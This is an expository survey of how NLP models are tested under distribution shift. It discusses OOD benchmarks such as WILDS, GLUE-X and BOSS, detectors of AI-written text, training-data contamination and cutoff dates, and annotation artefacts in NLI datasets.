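SST and IMDb have little in common except their subject matter. If a model trained on SST loses accuracy on IMDb, the cause could be a difference in the length of the texts, their style, the people who judged the sentiment or the rule they followed. For example, a review might complain about a slow first hour but give the film nine stars out of ten. A reader who saw only the complaint would call it negative, while IMDb labels the whole review positive because of its rating.

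A tester could separate these causes by changing one at a time. For example, if readers judged single sentences from IMDb reviews under SST's instructions, the two sets would differ mainly in who wrote the sentences.

### Unseen reviewers and demographic subgroups

*WILDS* (2020) describes a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Two of the datasets split text from a single source. In the Amazon dataset, the training and test reviews come from different reviewers. The website and rating system stay the same, so a loss of accuracy mainly reflects differences in how people write and how generously they rate.

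The CivilComments dataset contains 450,000 online comments. Crowdworkers marked whether each comment was toxic and which demographic identities it mentioned. Comments are grouped by the identities they mention, not by who wrote them. The identities in the test set also occur in training, whereas the other WILDS datasets have no overlap between training and test domains, according to *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021).

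A model might learn that comments mentioning a particular religion are usually toxic, and then flag harmless ones. Average accuracy can hide this if such comments are rare, so the benchmark uses worst-group accuracy. It combines each of eight identities with each of the two labels, which gives 16 groups, and takes the lowest accuracy among them:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct predictions in g / comments in g)

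Suppose a test set has 500 toxic and 500 harmless comments that mention each of two identities. The model wrongly flags 100 harmless comments that mention the first identity and misses 100 toxic comments that mention the second. Its accuracy is 90% for both identities, although the errors are of opposite kinds. Splitting each group by label shows that accuracy is 80% on harmless comments that mention the first identity and on toxic comments that mention the second.

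The worst-group score is also sensitive to chance because it is the lowest of 16 measurements. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on every group and each group has 100 comments, the worst-group score will average about 73%, assuming the groups' errors are independent. With 10,000 comments per group, it will average about 79%. A worst-group score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the smallest groups are.

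Average and worst-group accuracy can favour different models. In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, ordinary training gave the highest average accuracy on CivilComments but the lowest worst-group accuracy. Fish, a training method that favours updates useful to several domains, beat the best earlier method by 4% on worst-group accuracy and roughly matched ordinary training on average accuracy. *WILDS* explains that a high worst-group score relative to the average suggests that the model does not treat an identity as a sign of toxicity. A low relative score is harder to explain, because toxic comments about one group may be subtler.

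### GLUE-X: matching datasets by label type

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the training sets of GLUE and tests models on 13 other datasets, mostly popular ones with the same types of label. For example, a model trained on SST is tested on film reviews from IMDb, business reviews from Yelp and product reviews from Amazon.

Two datasets can use the same type of label but define it differently. GLUE-X takes models trained on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, and tests them on RTE, an NLI dataset. "A woman in a red coat is feeding the pigeons" entails "A woman is feeding the pigeons", but the two are not paraphrases because the second omits the coat. A model that has correctly learned MRPC's definition should reject this pair, which would be an error under RTE's. This concept shift results from the tester's choice to pair the two datasets.

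RoBERTa-large scored 95.0 on the three sentiment datasets but only 53.4 on the test sets for MRPC. Some of the difference probably comes from the labels, but we can't tell how much from the score. The model's average over seven tasks fell from 86.6 on GLUE to 65.1 on GLUE-X, a relative loss of 24.8%. Yang and colleagues give an average loss of 23.41% across models, but every model in their main table lost more than that, and the table's average is 26.4%.

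### BOSS: choosing pairs by distance and difficulty

Yuan and colleagues objected that researchers were choosing datasets by popularity, which could produce pairs that were too similar or too easy. For BOSS, their benchmark of five tasks, they chose the datasets as follows:

1. Choose a large and varied dataset for training.
2. Collect candidate test datasets, keep at most one from each source, and prefer those whose texts differ most from the training texts.
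3. Train a model on the training dataset, test it on the candidates, and prefer those on which its score falls furthest.

To measure distance, they used SimCSE, a sentence encoder that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, written e(x) below. They averaged the vectors of all the texts in each dataset and took the cosine similarity of the two averages:

μ_A = (1/|A|) Σ_{x∈A} e(x)

similarity(A, B) = 100 × cos(μ_A, μ_B)

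For sentiment analysis, they trained T5-large, a language model from 2019, on Amazon reviews of 29 types of product.

| Test dataset | Classes | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 | 100 | 90.9% | For training |
| DSC (product reviews) | 2 | 86.0 | 95.6% | No |
| DynaSent (adversarial sentences) | 3 | 57.3 | 47.4% | Yes |
| Yelp | 3 | 49.2 | 89.3% | No |
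| IMDb | 2 | 36.7 | 92.7% | No |
| SST | 3 | 33.7 | 75.2% | Yes |
| SemEval (tweets) | 3 | 24.7 | 49.9% | Yes |

Similarity to the training data is a poor guide to difficulty here. DynaSent is more similar than IMDb to the Amazon training data, yet the model did far worse on DynaSent. People wrote some of DynaSent's sentences to fool a model, which can make them hard even when their topics are close to those in the training data.

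The measure also gives SST and IMDb a similarity of 84.6, one of the highest values for any pair, although they differ in length, authorship and labelling. It therefore seems to reflect topic more than these properties. It does not use labels, so two datasets with identical texts and opposite labels would score 100.

Yuan and colleagues preferred SST to IMDb partly because accuracy fell further on SST. However, IMDb has no neutral class, and SST defines neutral differently from Amazon, which may explain part of the fall on SST. A neutral Amazon review has three stars, while a neutral SST sentence has a score in the middle fifth of the scale. On Yelp, where neutral also means three stars, the model scored 89.3%.

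### Does the selection guarantee a drop?

Choosing datasets on which a model does badly lowers scores on the finished benchmark, just as choosing individual examples by a model's errors does. Yuan and colleagues obtained scores on all their candidate datasets, so we can estimate how much the selection matters. The table below compares the average drop from the training dataset's own test score, in points, for all the candidates and for the three chosen for each task.

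| Task | Fall, all candidates | Fall, chosen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| Toxicity detection | 14.9 | 23.8 |
| NLI | 26.5 | 43.9 |
| Finding names in text | 22.6 | 25.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 28.4 | 42.3 |

Models already lost accuracy on the full set of candidates, and selection doubled the average loss for sentiment analysis. Yuan and colleagues selected partly for difficulty, but they also excluded candidates that were too similar or shared a source.

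Yuan and colleagues sometimes chose a harder test set over one that was less similar to the training data. For reading comprehension, the training dataset was SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia passages. The least similar candidate, at 42.8, was SQuAD Shifts, which adds passages from newspapers, Reddit and Amazon. They rejected it because the model still scored 89.0 on it. They kept AdversarialQA, the most similar candidate at 96.3, on which the model scored 51.2. They considered its similarity acceptable because its questions are about SQuAD's own passages. They made similar exceptions for a toxicity dataset and an NLI dataset that were built from the training data. AdversarialQA tests models on adversarial questions rather than a new domain, so averaging its score with those from new domains mixes two kinds of test.

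Choosing test datasets by difficulty also favours those with different label rules, just as keeping only the examples a model gets wrong favours mislabelled ones. A model that has learned the training dataset's rule perfectly can still do badly on a dataset that uses another rule. Unless the test builder compares the rules first, the largest drops in performance may come from the pairs of datasets whose rules differ most.

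The protocol is better suited to comparing training methods, because researchers learn little from a dataset on which every method succeeds. They cannot use the protocol's scores to estimate how much accuracy a model typically loses in a new domain. Yuan and colleagues go beyond comparing methods when they cite the large drop on DynaSent as a sign that OOD robustness remains a critical problem in sentiment analysis.

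The selection may also have favoured datasets that are especially hard for T5. Given instructions but no examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 73.3% on the three chosen sentiment datasets, compared with 57.5% for T5-large, although T5-large did better on Amazon. GPT-3.5 Turbo's much broader training could also explain the gap, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have seen some of the test data. They also used BOSS to study how in-distribution and OOD scores rise together during training.

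### An audit of 101 splits

Gupta and colleagues looked for splits that no longer caused a drop in performance. They collected training and test pairs from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022, and kept 101 pairs whose training datasets were in common use. Some of the test sets were challenge sets rather than new domains. They fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on each training dataset.

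On 14 splits, at least one model scored above 90% in distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the OOD test. Gupta and colleagues allowed 3 points for random variation and concluded that further work on these splits was unlikely to teach researchers much about robustness. The criterion is lenient because only one of the 19 models has to meet it, but on most of the 14 splits even a small model did.

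Some of the remaining 87 splits were not failures. On these, models scored about as well on OOD data as in distribution, but their in-distribution scores were below 90%, so a gap could still appear as they improve. The clearest failures included almost all the splits for paraphrase identification and claim verification (deciding whether evidence supports a claim). In reading comprehension, no model both scored above 90 in distribution and kept a similar score on OOD data. Sentiment analysis and NLI had less room for improvement.

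The results also varied within a task. Models trained on MultiNLI did well on SNLI and on MultiNLI genres absent from training, but did poorly on Dialogue NLI, which is based on conversations. GLUE-X includes the first two test sets but not Dialogue NLI. The audit tested models from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may have solved more of the splits.

### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

Similar scores on two datasets do not prove that a change of domain costs nothing, because the test dataset may be easier. Let A(S→T) be the accuracy of a model trained on source S and tested on target T. The drop has two parts:

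A(S→S) − A(S→T) = [A(S→S) − A(T→T)] + [A(T→T) − A(S→T)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two datasets. The second is the performance lost by training on the source instead of the target. If the target is easier, the first bracket is negative and can offset a large loss in the second. To separate the two, a tester needs a comparison model trained on the target.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) make nearly this comparison in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*. They trained a RoBERTa model to distinguish human, machine and mixed writing in student theses and paper abstracts. Its accuracy was 93.7% on those kinds of text and 72.7% on English-language exam essays, rising to 91.5% on the essays after some further training on essays. If 91.5% is a fair estimate of A(T→T), the essays' greater difficulty explains only 2.2 of the 21 percentage points lost, and their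 unfamiliarity explains the other 18.8.

### Detecting AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text are often used on topics and language models that were absent from their training data. Shen and colleagues tested fine-tuned RoBERTa detectors under two protocols. To test topic shift, they used MAGE, a collection with ten domains and text from 27 language models. They tested on each domain in turn after training on the other nine, and kept the set of language models the same. To test cross-benchmark transfer, they trained on one benchmark and tested on another, so the topics and the language models could both change.

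They report two scores. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one, so guessing gives 0.5. The detection rate at 1% false positives is the share of machine-written texts the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of human-written texts.

In distribution, the MAGE detector had an AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80.1% of machine-generated texts. Under topic shift, these figures averaged 0.934 and 58.8%. The detection rate ranged from 27.4% on news articles to 86.6% on posts from a debating forum. The forum rate is higher than the in-distribution average, although Shen and colleagues write that the detector fell well short of its in-distribution performance in all ten rounds.

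The results across benchmarks were more extreme. Each cell below gives the detection rate, with AUROC in brackets.

| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 99.9% (1.000) | 3.4% (0.533) | 34.0% (0.785) | 26.2% (0.752) |
| MAGE (mixed) | 52.9% (0.931) | 80.1% (0.982) | 3.8% (0.718) | 24.2% (0.787) |
| FAID (academic) | 83.2% (0.949) | 3.5% (0.551) | 92.4% (0.997) | 37.5% (0.828) |
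| MIRAGE (mixed) | 89.1% (0.995) | 11.9% (0.605) | 4.2% (0.920) | 78.4% (0.976) |

The average detection rate across benchmarks is 31%, but the rate for a given pair of benchmarks depends on which one the detector was trained on. The detector trained on MIRAGE caught 89.1% of machine-written peer reviews, while the one trained on peer reviews caught only 26.2% of MIRAGE's machine texts. A detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss most machine texts. The MIRAGE detector had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of the machine texts there, because too many human texts received scores as high as the machine ones.

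Changing the benchmark can also change what counts as machine text. MIRAGE's training examples pair human texts with versions that GPT-3.5 polished, and the polished versions count as machine text. FAID has a separate label for mixed human and machine writing, but Shen and colleagues group this writing with machine text when they convert to a two-way score. Some of the losses may therefore come from different definitions rather than from unfamiliar topics or language models.

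Testing a detector on another benchmark is not always harder than testing it on another topic. The MAGE detector detected 89.6% of machine texts in HC3, an early collection of ChatGPT answers, a higher share than on MAGE. Early ChatGPT text may be easy to detect, but Shen and colleagues did not train a detector on HC3, so there is no A(T→T) to check this against.

Even these detection rates are optimistic, because holding false positives at 1% in a new domain requires human texts from that domain to set the threshold. In practice, detectors usually keep their original threshold. In the topic-shift experiment, a fixed threshold of 0.95 probability of being machine-written would have falsely flagged 3,019 of 5,000 human texts (60%).

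## What is out of distribution for a model trained on the web?

Whether a test set is out of distribution depends on the model's training data. Developers pretrain large language models on vast collections of web text that they rarely release, so outsiders can seldom examine the data. Testing on tweets made sense for a model that had learned sentiment only from film reviews, but a model pretrained on the web was probably trained on plenty of both.

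A model trained on the web may have already seen the supposedly new domain, in which case the test is not out of distribution. Contamination is a separate problem, in which the model has seen the test items themselves, or close copies of them, and may be recalling the correct answers from training.

A test set can come from a domain covered by a model's training data even when most of its items are new. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) searched the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open language model, for word sequences from two natural language inference (NLI) benchmarks. They found over 70% of the sampled premises from the first two rounds of ANLI, whose passages come from Wikipedia, but only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses.

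Other benchmarks show signs of contamination. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in well-known software projects. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), models given only the bug report named the faulty file up to 76% of the time in these projects, compared with up to 53% in others. The other projects may also have been harder, so the gap only suggests contamination.

Researchers have tried to get around the missing information by measuring shift relative to data they do control, testing on text newer than the model, and writing new test items.

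### LENS: shift relative to the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, which the tester can choose. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) define shift as the difference between the prompts a model was fine-tuned on and those it later receives. They call their framework LENS.

The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 English conversations and used the first prompt and first response from each. They split them in three ways:

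- **Time:** 12 equal parts in order of date, called "months". A model trains on prompts up to one month and faces prompts from a later one. This gives 64 settings.
- **User group:** eight groups, based on how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. A model trains on one group and faces another, which gives 56 settings.
- **Place:** nine cities, states and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Training on one and testing on another gives 72 settings.

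The 192 settings use 27 different training sets. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each, producing 81 models. In every setting, they compared the model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on an equal number of prompts from the target group. Both answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which response was better or declared a tie.

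They measured shift mainly with MAUVE, which other researchers had designed to compare machine-written text with human text. It turns each prompt into a vector and sorts the vectors into clusters. Let P and Q be the shares of training and test prompts in each cluster, and let R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q be a mixture of the two. Each λ between 0 and 1 gives a point

(exp(−c · KL(Q‖R_λ)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R_λ)))

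where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another and c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. It is 1 if the two collections fill the clusters in the same proportions and close to 0 if they share almost none. It uses only the prompts, so it measures a change in P(x) and cannot detect a change in what counts as a good response.

The results below are averages over the three base models. The last column leaves out ties.

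| Split | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Won | Tied | Lost, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% | 98% |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% | 54% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% | 99% |

Prompts differ much more between these groups than between random samples. MAUVE fell and losses tended to rise as the gap between training and test months grew.

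### What does a 73% loss mean?

The paper's abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the model lost to the oracle, rather than a fall in accuracy. A loss rate shows how consistently the judge prefers one model, but not by how much. If a judge would rate one model's responses 80 out of 100 and another's 79 on every prompt, the second model would have a loss rate of 100% even though its responses were only one point worse.

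The rates for the time splits add up to 97%, including 16% ties, so two equally good models would each lose about 41% of the comparisons. The observed loss rate of 44% is only slightly higher. Including the time splits in an average of 73% makes their effect look much larger than it was.

The oracle also has less of an advantage in the time splits. When the test prompts come from the last month, it trains on a random sample from all 12 months, so only about a twelfth of its training prompts are from that month. Its competitor may have trained on 11 of those months. In the other two splits, the oracle trains only on the target group and its competitor only on a different one. This may be why user groups have twice the loss rate of the time splits, even though their MAUVE is higher, which means less shift. The same MAUVE can go with very different losses. MAUVE was 0.54 for a model trained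 on Tokyo's prompts and tested on California's, and that model lost 77% of its comparisons.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. It was instructed to ignore the order and length of the responses, but it may not have done so. Showing it each pair in both orders would reveal whether order mattered. GPT-4o might also favour responses that sound like OpenAI's models, though this shouldn't help the oracle much, because both competitors were trained on such responses.

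A more serious concern is that the oracle may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed identical prompts and kept the oracle's training prompts separate from the test prompts. But they divided each group by prompt, not by person, so the same person's requests can appear in both sets. Heavy users often reuse a template. One template asks for a "very short, concise & clear" reply to a message, with a new message each time. Variations of it came up several times in a small sample that Seegmiller and Preum read by hand. Each variation counts as a unique prompt, so an oracle trained on some of them has an advantage on the rest.

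The same problem could affect places if a few people sent many of the prompts from one place. The published examples from Pennsylvania include two requests for scripts about American college sport, and both examples from Massachusetts are requests for a "vividly detailed" story. These similarities may reflect individual habits more than regional ones.

Templates probably don't explain everything. Low-volume users wrote more varied prompts, so their oracles should have gained less from near-copies. But loss rates varied little across the user-group settings (the standard deviation was about 4 points), so something that affects all the groups must also contribute. The experiment does not identify it. A win rate of 1% or 2% is surprisingly low for two versions of the same base model. Training the oracle on prompts from other people in the target group, after removing near-copies, would show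 how much of its advantage comes from information about the group. Adding a competitor trained on random WildChat prompts would show how much the narrow training sets matter.

Defining shift this way avoids guessing about the pretraining data, since every model in a comparison shares the same base. But this definition does not show that the prompts were new to that base model. Seegmiller and Preum also measured perplexity, which barely differed from the random baseline. They suggest that pretraining had already made the prompts fairly predictable. Outsiders also can't use this definition for a commercial model if its fine-tuning data are secret too.

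### Text newer than the model

A model cannot have memorised a text that did not exist when its training ended. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) therefore regularly collect new fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code to test base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They compared 80 models on the July 2026 edition, which has 500 samples in each of 14 categories.

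The score is a compression rate. A model that gives high probabilities to the words that actually come next can encode a text in fewer bits. If a text s has n bytes and the model gives its tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the rate is

CR(s) = 100 × (−Σ log₂ p_t) / 8n

A 1,000-byte text takes up 8,000 bits. If a model can encode it in 480 bits, its compression rate is 6%, and lower is better. The test needs no answer key. Gemma-4-31B had the lowest average rate of the 25 models in the main table, at 6.00%. Models with lower rates on scientific papers and code tended to score higher on MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.88.

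New text isn't necessarily from a new distribution. A news report from July 2026 may have the same style and subject as thousands from 2025. The age of the training data seems to matter less than its contents. Llama 2 13B, released in 2023, compressed the 2026 news slightly better than the similarly sized Qwen3-14B from 2025 (7.99% against 8.35%), although it did worse on code and scientific papers. Tan and colleagues' benchmark therefore protects well against memorisation but gives weaker evidence about how models handle an unfamiliar domain.

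Even that protection depends on knowing when training ended. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports stated cutoffs ranging from June 2024 for GPT-4.1 to June 2026 for Anthropic's current models. In the sources it examined, the developers of DeepSeek and Qwen stated no cutoff. A stated cutoff may also cover only pretraining. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data end in September 2025, but its later training used data up to May 2026.

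*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) shows how a test published after a model's stated training cutoff may still be in its training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a stated cutoff of January 2025 and was tested on the July 2025 physics olympiad. But Google released the model in February 2026, so the exam could have entered its later training data. The release date is a safer limit, at least for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can't change copies that people already have. But it leaves much less to test on. When *CurveShift* (2026) restricted a coding benchmark to problems published after each model's release, only about 15% of the model–problem pairs remained.

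A late publication date doesn't ensure that the content is new either. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that some fact-checking articles published after models' cutoffs concerned older facts, such as the cancellation of a fireworks display in 2022, so models could answer from memory. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have seen other copies of a text, and that each edition becomes less reliable as a test as newer models train on it.

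### Why a drop after the cutoff is ambiguous

Many researchers compare a model's scores on test items from before and after its training cutoff, and treat a drop as a sign of contamination. This inference is sometimes strong. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming contest problems and records their dates. One DeepSeek model from 2023 solved around 60% of the LeetCode problems from May of that year and almost none from September. Other models showed no comparable change over the same months, so harder problems are unlikely to explain the drop.

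Smaller drops are harder to interpret because items from different dates also differ in difficulty. Average scores on *LiveBench* (2024), which regularly replaces some of its questions, fell by about 1.2% after its first two updates, and its makers attribute this to harder questions. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates the two causes by adding control models whose cutoffs are later than every problem in the test. The controls could have seen all of the problems, so a fall in their scores should reflect difficulty alone. If A is accuracy before or after the target model's cutoff, the estimated effect of contamination is

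(A_before − A_after) for the target − (A_before − A_after) for the controls

If the target's score falls from 60% to 45% and the controls' from 80% to 70%, contamination accounts for 5 of the target's 15 lost points, assuming that harder problems affect both equally. If the controls have memorised the later problems, their scores will fall too little, and the method will count some of the effect of difficulty as contamination. For one version of DeepSeek-V3, the estimate was 5.1 points with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 11.5, and the clearest effects were at dates other than the model's cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* therefore does not claim to have detected contamination.

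Another approach is to compare older and newer items of similar difficulty. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published research findings, did this for 40 tasks and found no consistent advantage for older ones. But with so few tasks, the scores varied too much to rule out a moderate effect.

Topics and vocabulary also change over time. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that texts from before and after a cutoff can be separated by signs of their date, without using the language model. Any of these differences could affect a model's score even if it had memorised nothing.

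Whether a model does worse on material from after its training cutoff can depend on the form of the question. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers spread over 26 months. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. The researchers then had three of the models fill in key terms removed from sentences in the papers' abstracts, and all three did worse after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On similar questions from another set of papers, Llama-3.1-405B's score fell from 48.1% before the cutoff to 42.9% after it.

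Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised the original wording and no longer benefit from it once the material is rewritten. Fill-in-the-gap questions also depend more on current terminology than calculations do, so a change of topic could contribute to the drop. Their LiveCodeBench result is better evidence of memorisation, because the drop disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems, even though the underlying solutions stayed the same. In either case, the absence of a drop does not prove that a test is uncontaminated.

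### Newly written items: memorisation or shortcuts?

Writing new items lets a tester control what is new about them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used this approach to explain why models still labelled many MultiNLI pairs correctly after every noun had been deleted. The models did much worse on ANLI with its nouns deleted.

One explanation is that models have memorised MultiNLI because it is old and widely copied. The other is that its hypotheses contain shortcuts that remain after the deletion. For example, removing the nouns from "A woman is not feeding the pigeons" leaves "A is not feeding the", in which "not" still suggests a contradiction. Keeping only the nouns and verbs leaves "woman is feeding pigeons", which no longer contains that clue.

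To compare models with different starting scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate the share of above-chance performance that survives an edit:

R = 100 × (score after the edit − chance) / (original score − chance)

With three labels, chance accuracy is 33.3%, so a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps 36.7 of its 56.7 points above chance, or 65%. Where possible, the results were also corrected for models' tendency to give the same answer to most edited pairs. When nouns were removed, the seven large language models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI.

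Pairs whose premises occurred in OLMo's training data were no more robust than other pairs. But a premise can occur in the data without its hypothesis or label, and too few hypotheses occurred there to test them separately.

The stronger test used 368 new pairs. The premises came from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026, and the researchers excluded any that shared a run of 13 words with OLMo's data. Two language models that were not part of the test wrote most of the hypotheses, some using MultiNLI's original instructions and examples, and others under instructions to avoid the best-known clues. Volunteers then labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which everyone agreed with the intended label. This left 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style and 148 without the clues. The other 52 came from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

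No model could have memorised these pairs, so memorisation gives no reason to expect models to be more robust on the ones in MultiNLI's style. Each cell below gives the share of its above-chance performance that a model kept.

| Model | No nouns: MultiNLI style | No nouns: without clues | Only nouns and verbs: MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: without clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
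| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | not tested | not tested |

All eight models were more robust on the pairs in MultiNLI's style when the nouns were removed. The order reversed when the edit removed the small words that carry the clues. Some individual differences, such as DeepSeek's 53% against 49%, could easily be due to chance in sets of this size. The reversal is more convincing because it is larger and is what we would expect if the models relied on a shortcut.

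However, the two styles differ in other ways. For example, the hypotheses without clues are longer. Most pairs also had only one annotator. The models scored between 93% and 100% on the unedited pairs, so they could draw the inferences without the clues. They may use shortcuts only when an edit leaves little other information to use.

The result rules out recall of these particular items, but it does not show where the models learned the shortcuts. They may have learned them from MultiNLI's own training set, if it was in their pretraining data. Exposure to a dataset can therefore help a model on new items that people write in the same way. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also say they cannot rule out that the commercial models memorised the original MultiNLI.

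Models can answer some test questions from general knowledge they learned from the web. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance when they saw the questions without the passages. They probably knew many of the answers already, so even newly written questions about known facts may not test whether a model can read the evidence.

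### New items from an old template

A program can generate new test items much faster than people can write them. CLadder, a program from 2023, fills templates with variables, probabilities and a causal diagram to produce yes-or-no questions about the effect of one variable on another. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used it to generate 9,866 questions. Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90% on them.

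However, the templates have patterns of their own. Many questions give the probability of an outcome without a treatment, then the probability with it, and ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough to answer correctly. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, reached 87% using superficial features of the text. Four open language models scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning. All four exceeded 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 generated examples, and 94% after fine-tuning on 16,000.

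Clarke and colleagues then removed the background conditions and the description of the causal diagram, which a formal solution needs. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, making the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The second result is better evidence of shortcuts, because the first shows only that models can usually answer the questions without the diagram, and a model that understood the diagram might also have guessed correctly without it.

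Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its data on the web. They have no direct evidence of this, and although newer models do better on CLadder, they also do better on most other things. On CounterBench, an independent test with similar questions, the leading models scored close to 50%, which is chance. This fits the explanation, but the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79% there, so some superficial patterns do carry over. It is unclear why the leading models did not benefit from them.

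Regenerating CLadder's items prevents a model from recalling the answers, but the old and new items come from the same data-generating process. A newly generated set is therefore an in-distribution test for a model trained on the published examples.

### What remains unknown without the training data

Suppose a model has memorised a share m of a test's items. Its score is

A = m × A_seen + (1 − m) × A_unseen

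A score of 80% could come from a model that has memorised nothing and answers 80% of new items correctly, or from one that has memorised half the items and answers 60% of the rest correctly. The tester can't distinguish these cases from the score alone. A fresh test can estimate accuracy on unseen items, but only if its items are as difficult as the old ones.

Membership inference tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data by looking for signs in the model's behaviour, such as unusually high probabilities. To measure how often such a method gives false alarms, a tester needs similar texts that were certainly not in the data. Testers can use texts written after the model's training cutoff, but these differ in date from the training texts. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) adds that official cutoffs may be inaccurate, because developers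 can update a model without changing the stated date.

These methods can also give high values when a model has seen the source of a test item but not the item itself. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that, for OLMo 3 32B, one of the methods gave its highest values on the first two rounds of ANLI. The search of OLMo's data suggested that this was because the model had seen many of the Wikipedia passages but few of the hypotheses. Without access to the data, a tester could have taken those values as evidence that the benchmark had leaked.

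Researchers can search open training data for test items, but an exact search misses paraphrases and translations. Even a developer with all the data would have to decide how similar a training text can be to a test item before the item no longer counts as new.

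## How are dataset artefacts found?

Reading a dataset one example at a time rarely uncovers an artefact, because every example that contains it can be correctly labelled. As Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, the pattern is visible only across the whole dataset. Researchers therefore look for artefacts by counting features or by training models on too little of the input to do the task properly.

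### How instructions leave clues

For SNLI and MultiNLI, crowdworkers were given a premise and asked to write three hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers wrote these hypotheses in habitual ways. The hypotheses below were all written for an SNLI premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock.

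| Label | Habit | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Leave out gender or exact number | "There are at least three people on a loading dock." |
| Neutral | Add a purpose | "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." |
| Contradiction | Negate something | "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." |

Negating the premise is a quick way to contradict it, so words such as "no", "never" and "nobody" came to predict contradiction. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), this correlation does not appear in text people produce under more natural conditions.

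The instructions may have encouraged some of the habits. SNLI's guidelines paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. The guidelines' neutral example added a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues did not try other instructions, so they could not confirm the cause.

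The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. About half of SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Other tasks have similar shortcuts. Li and colleagues describe reading-comprehension models that answer a "when" question by finding a date in the passage.

### Hypothesis-only models

A partial-input baseline measures how well dataset artefacts predict the label. The tester removes part of the input from every training and test example, then trains and tests a new model on what is left. For NLI, testers usually remove the premise, because nobody can properly tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they haven't seen.

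Gururangan and colleagues did this with fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words. The results are old, but they changed how researchers saw these datasets.

| Test set | Always choosing the most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
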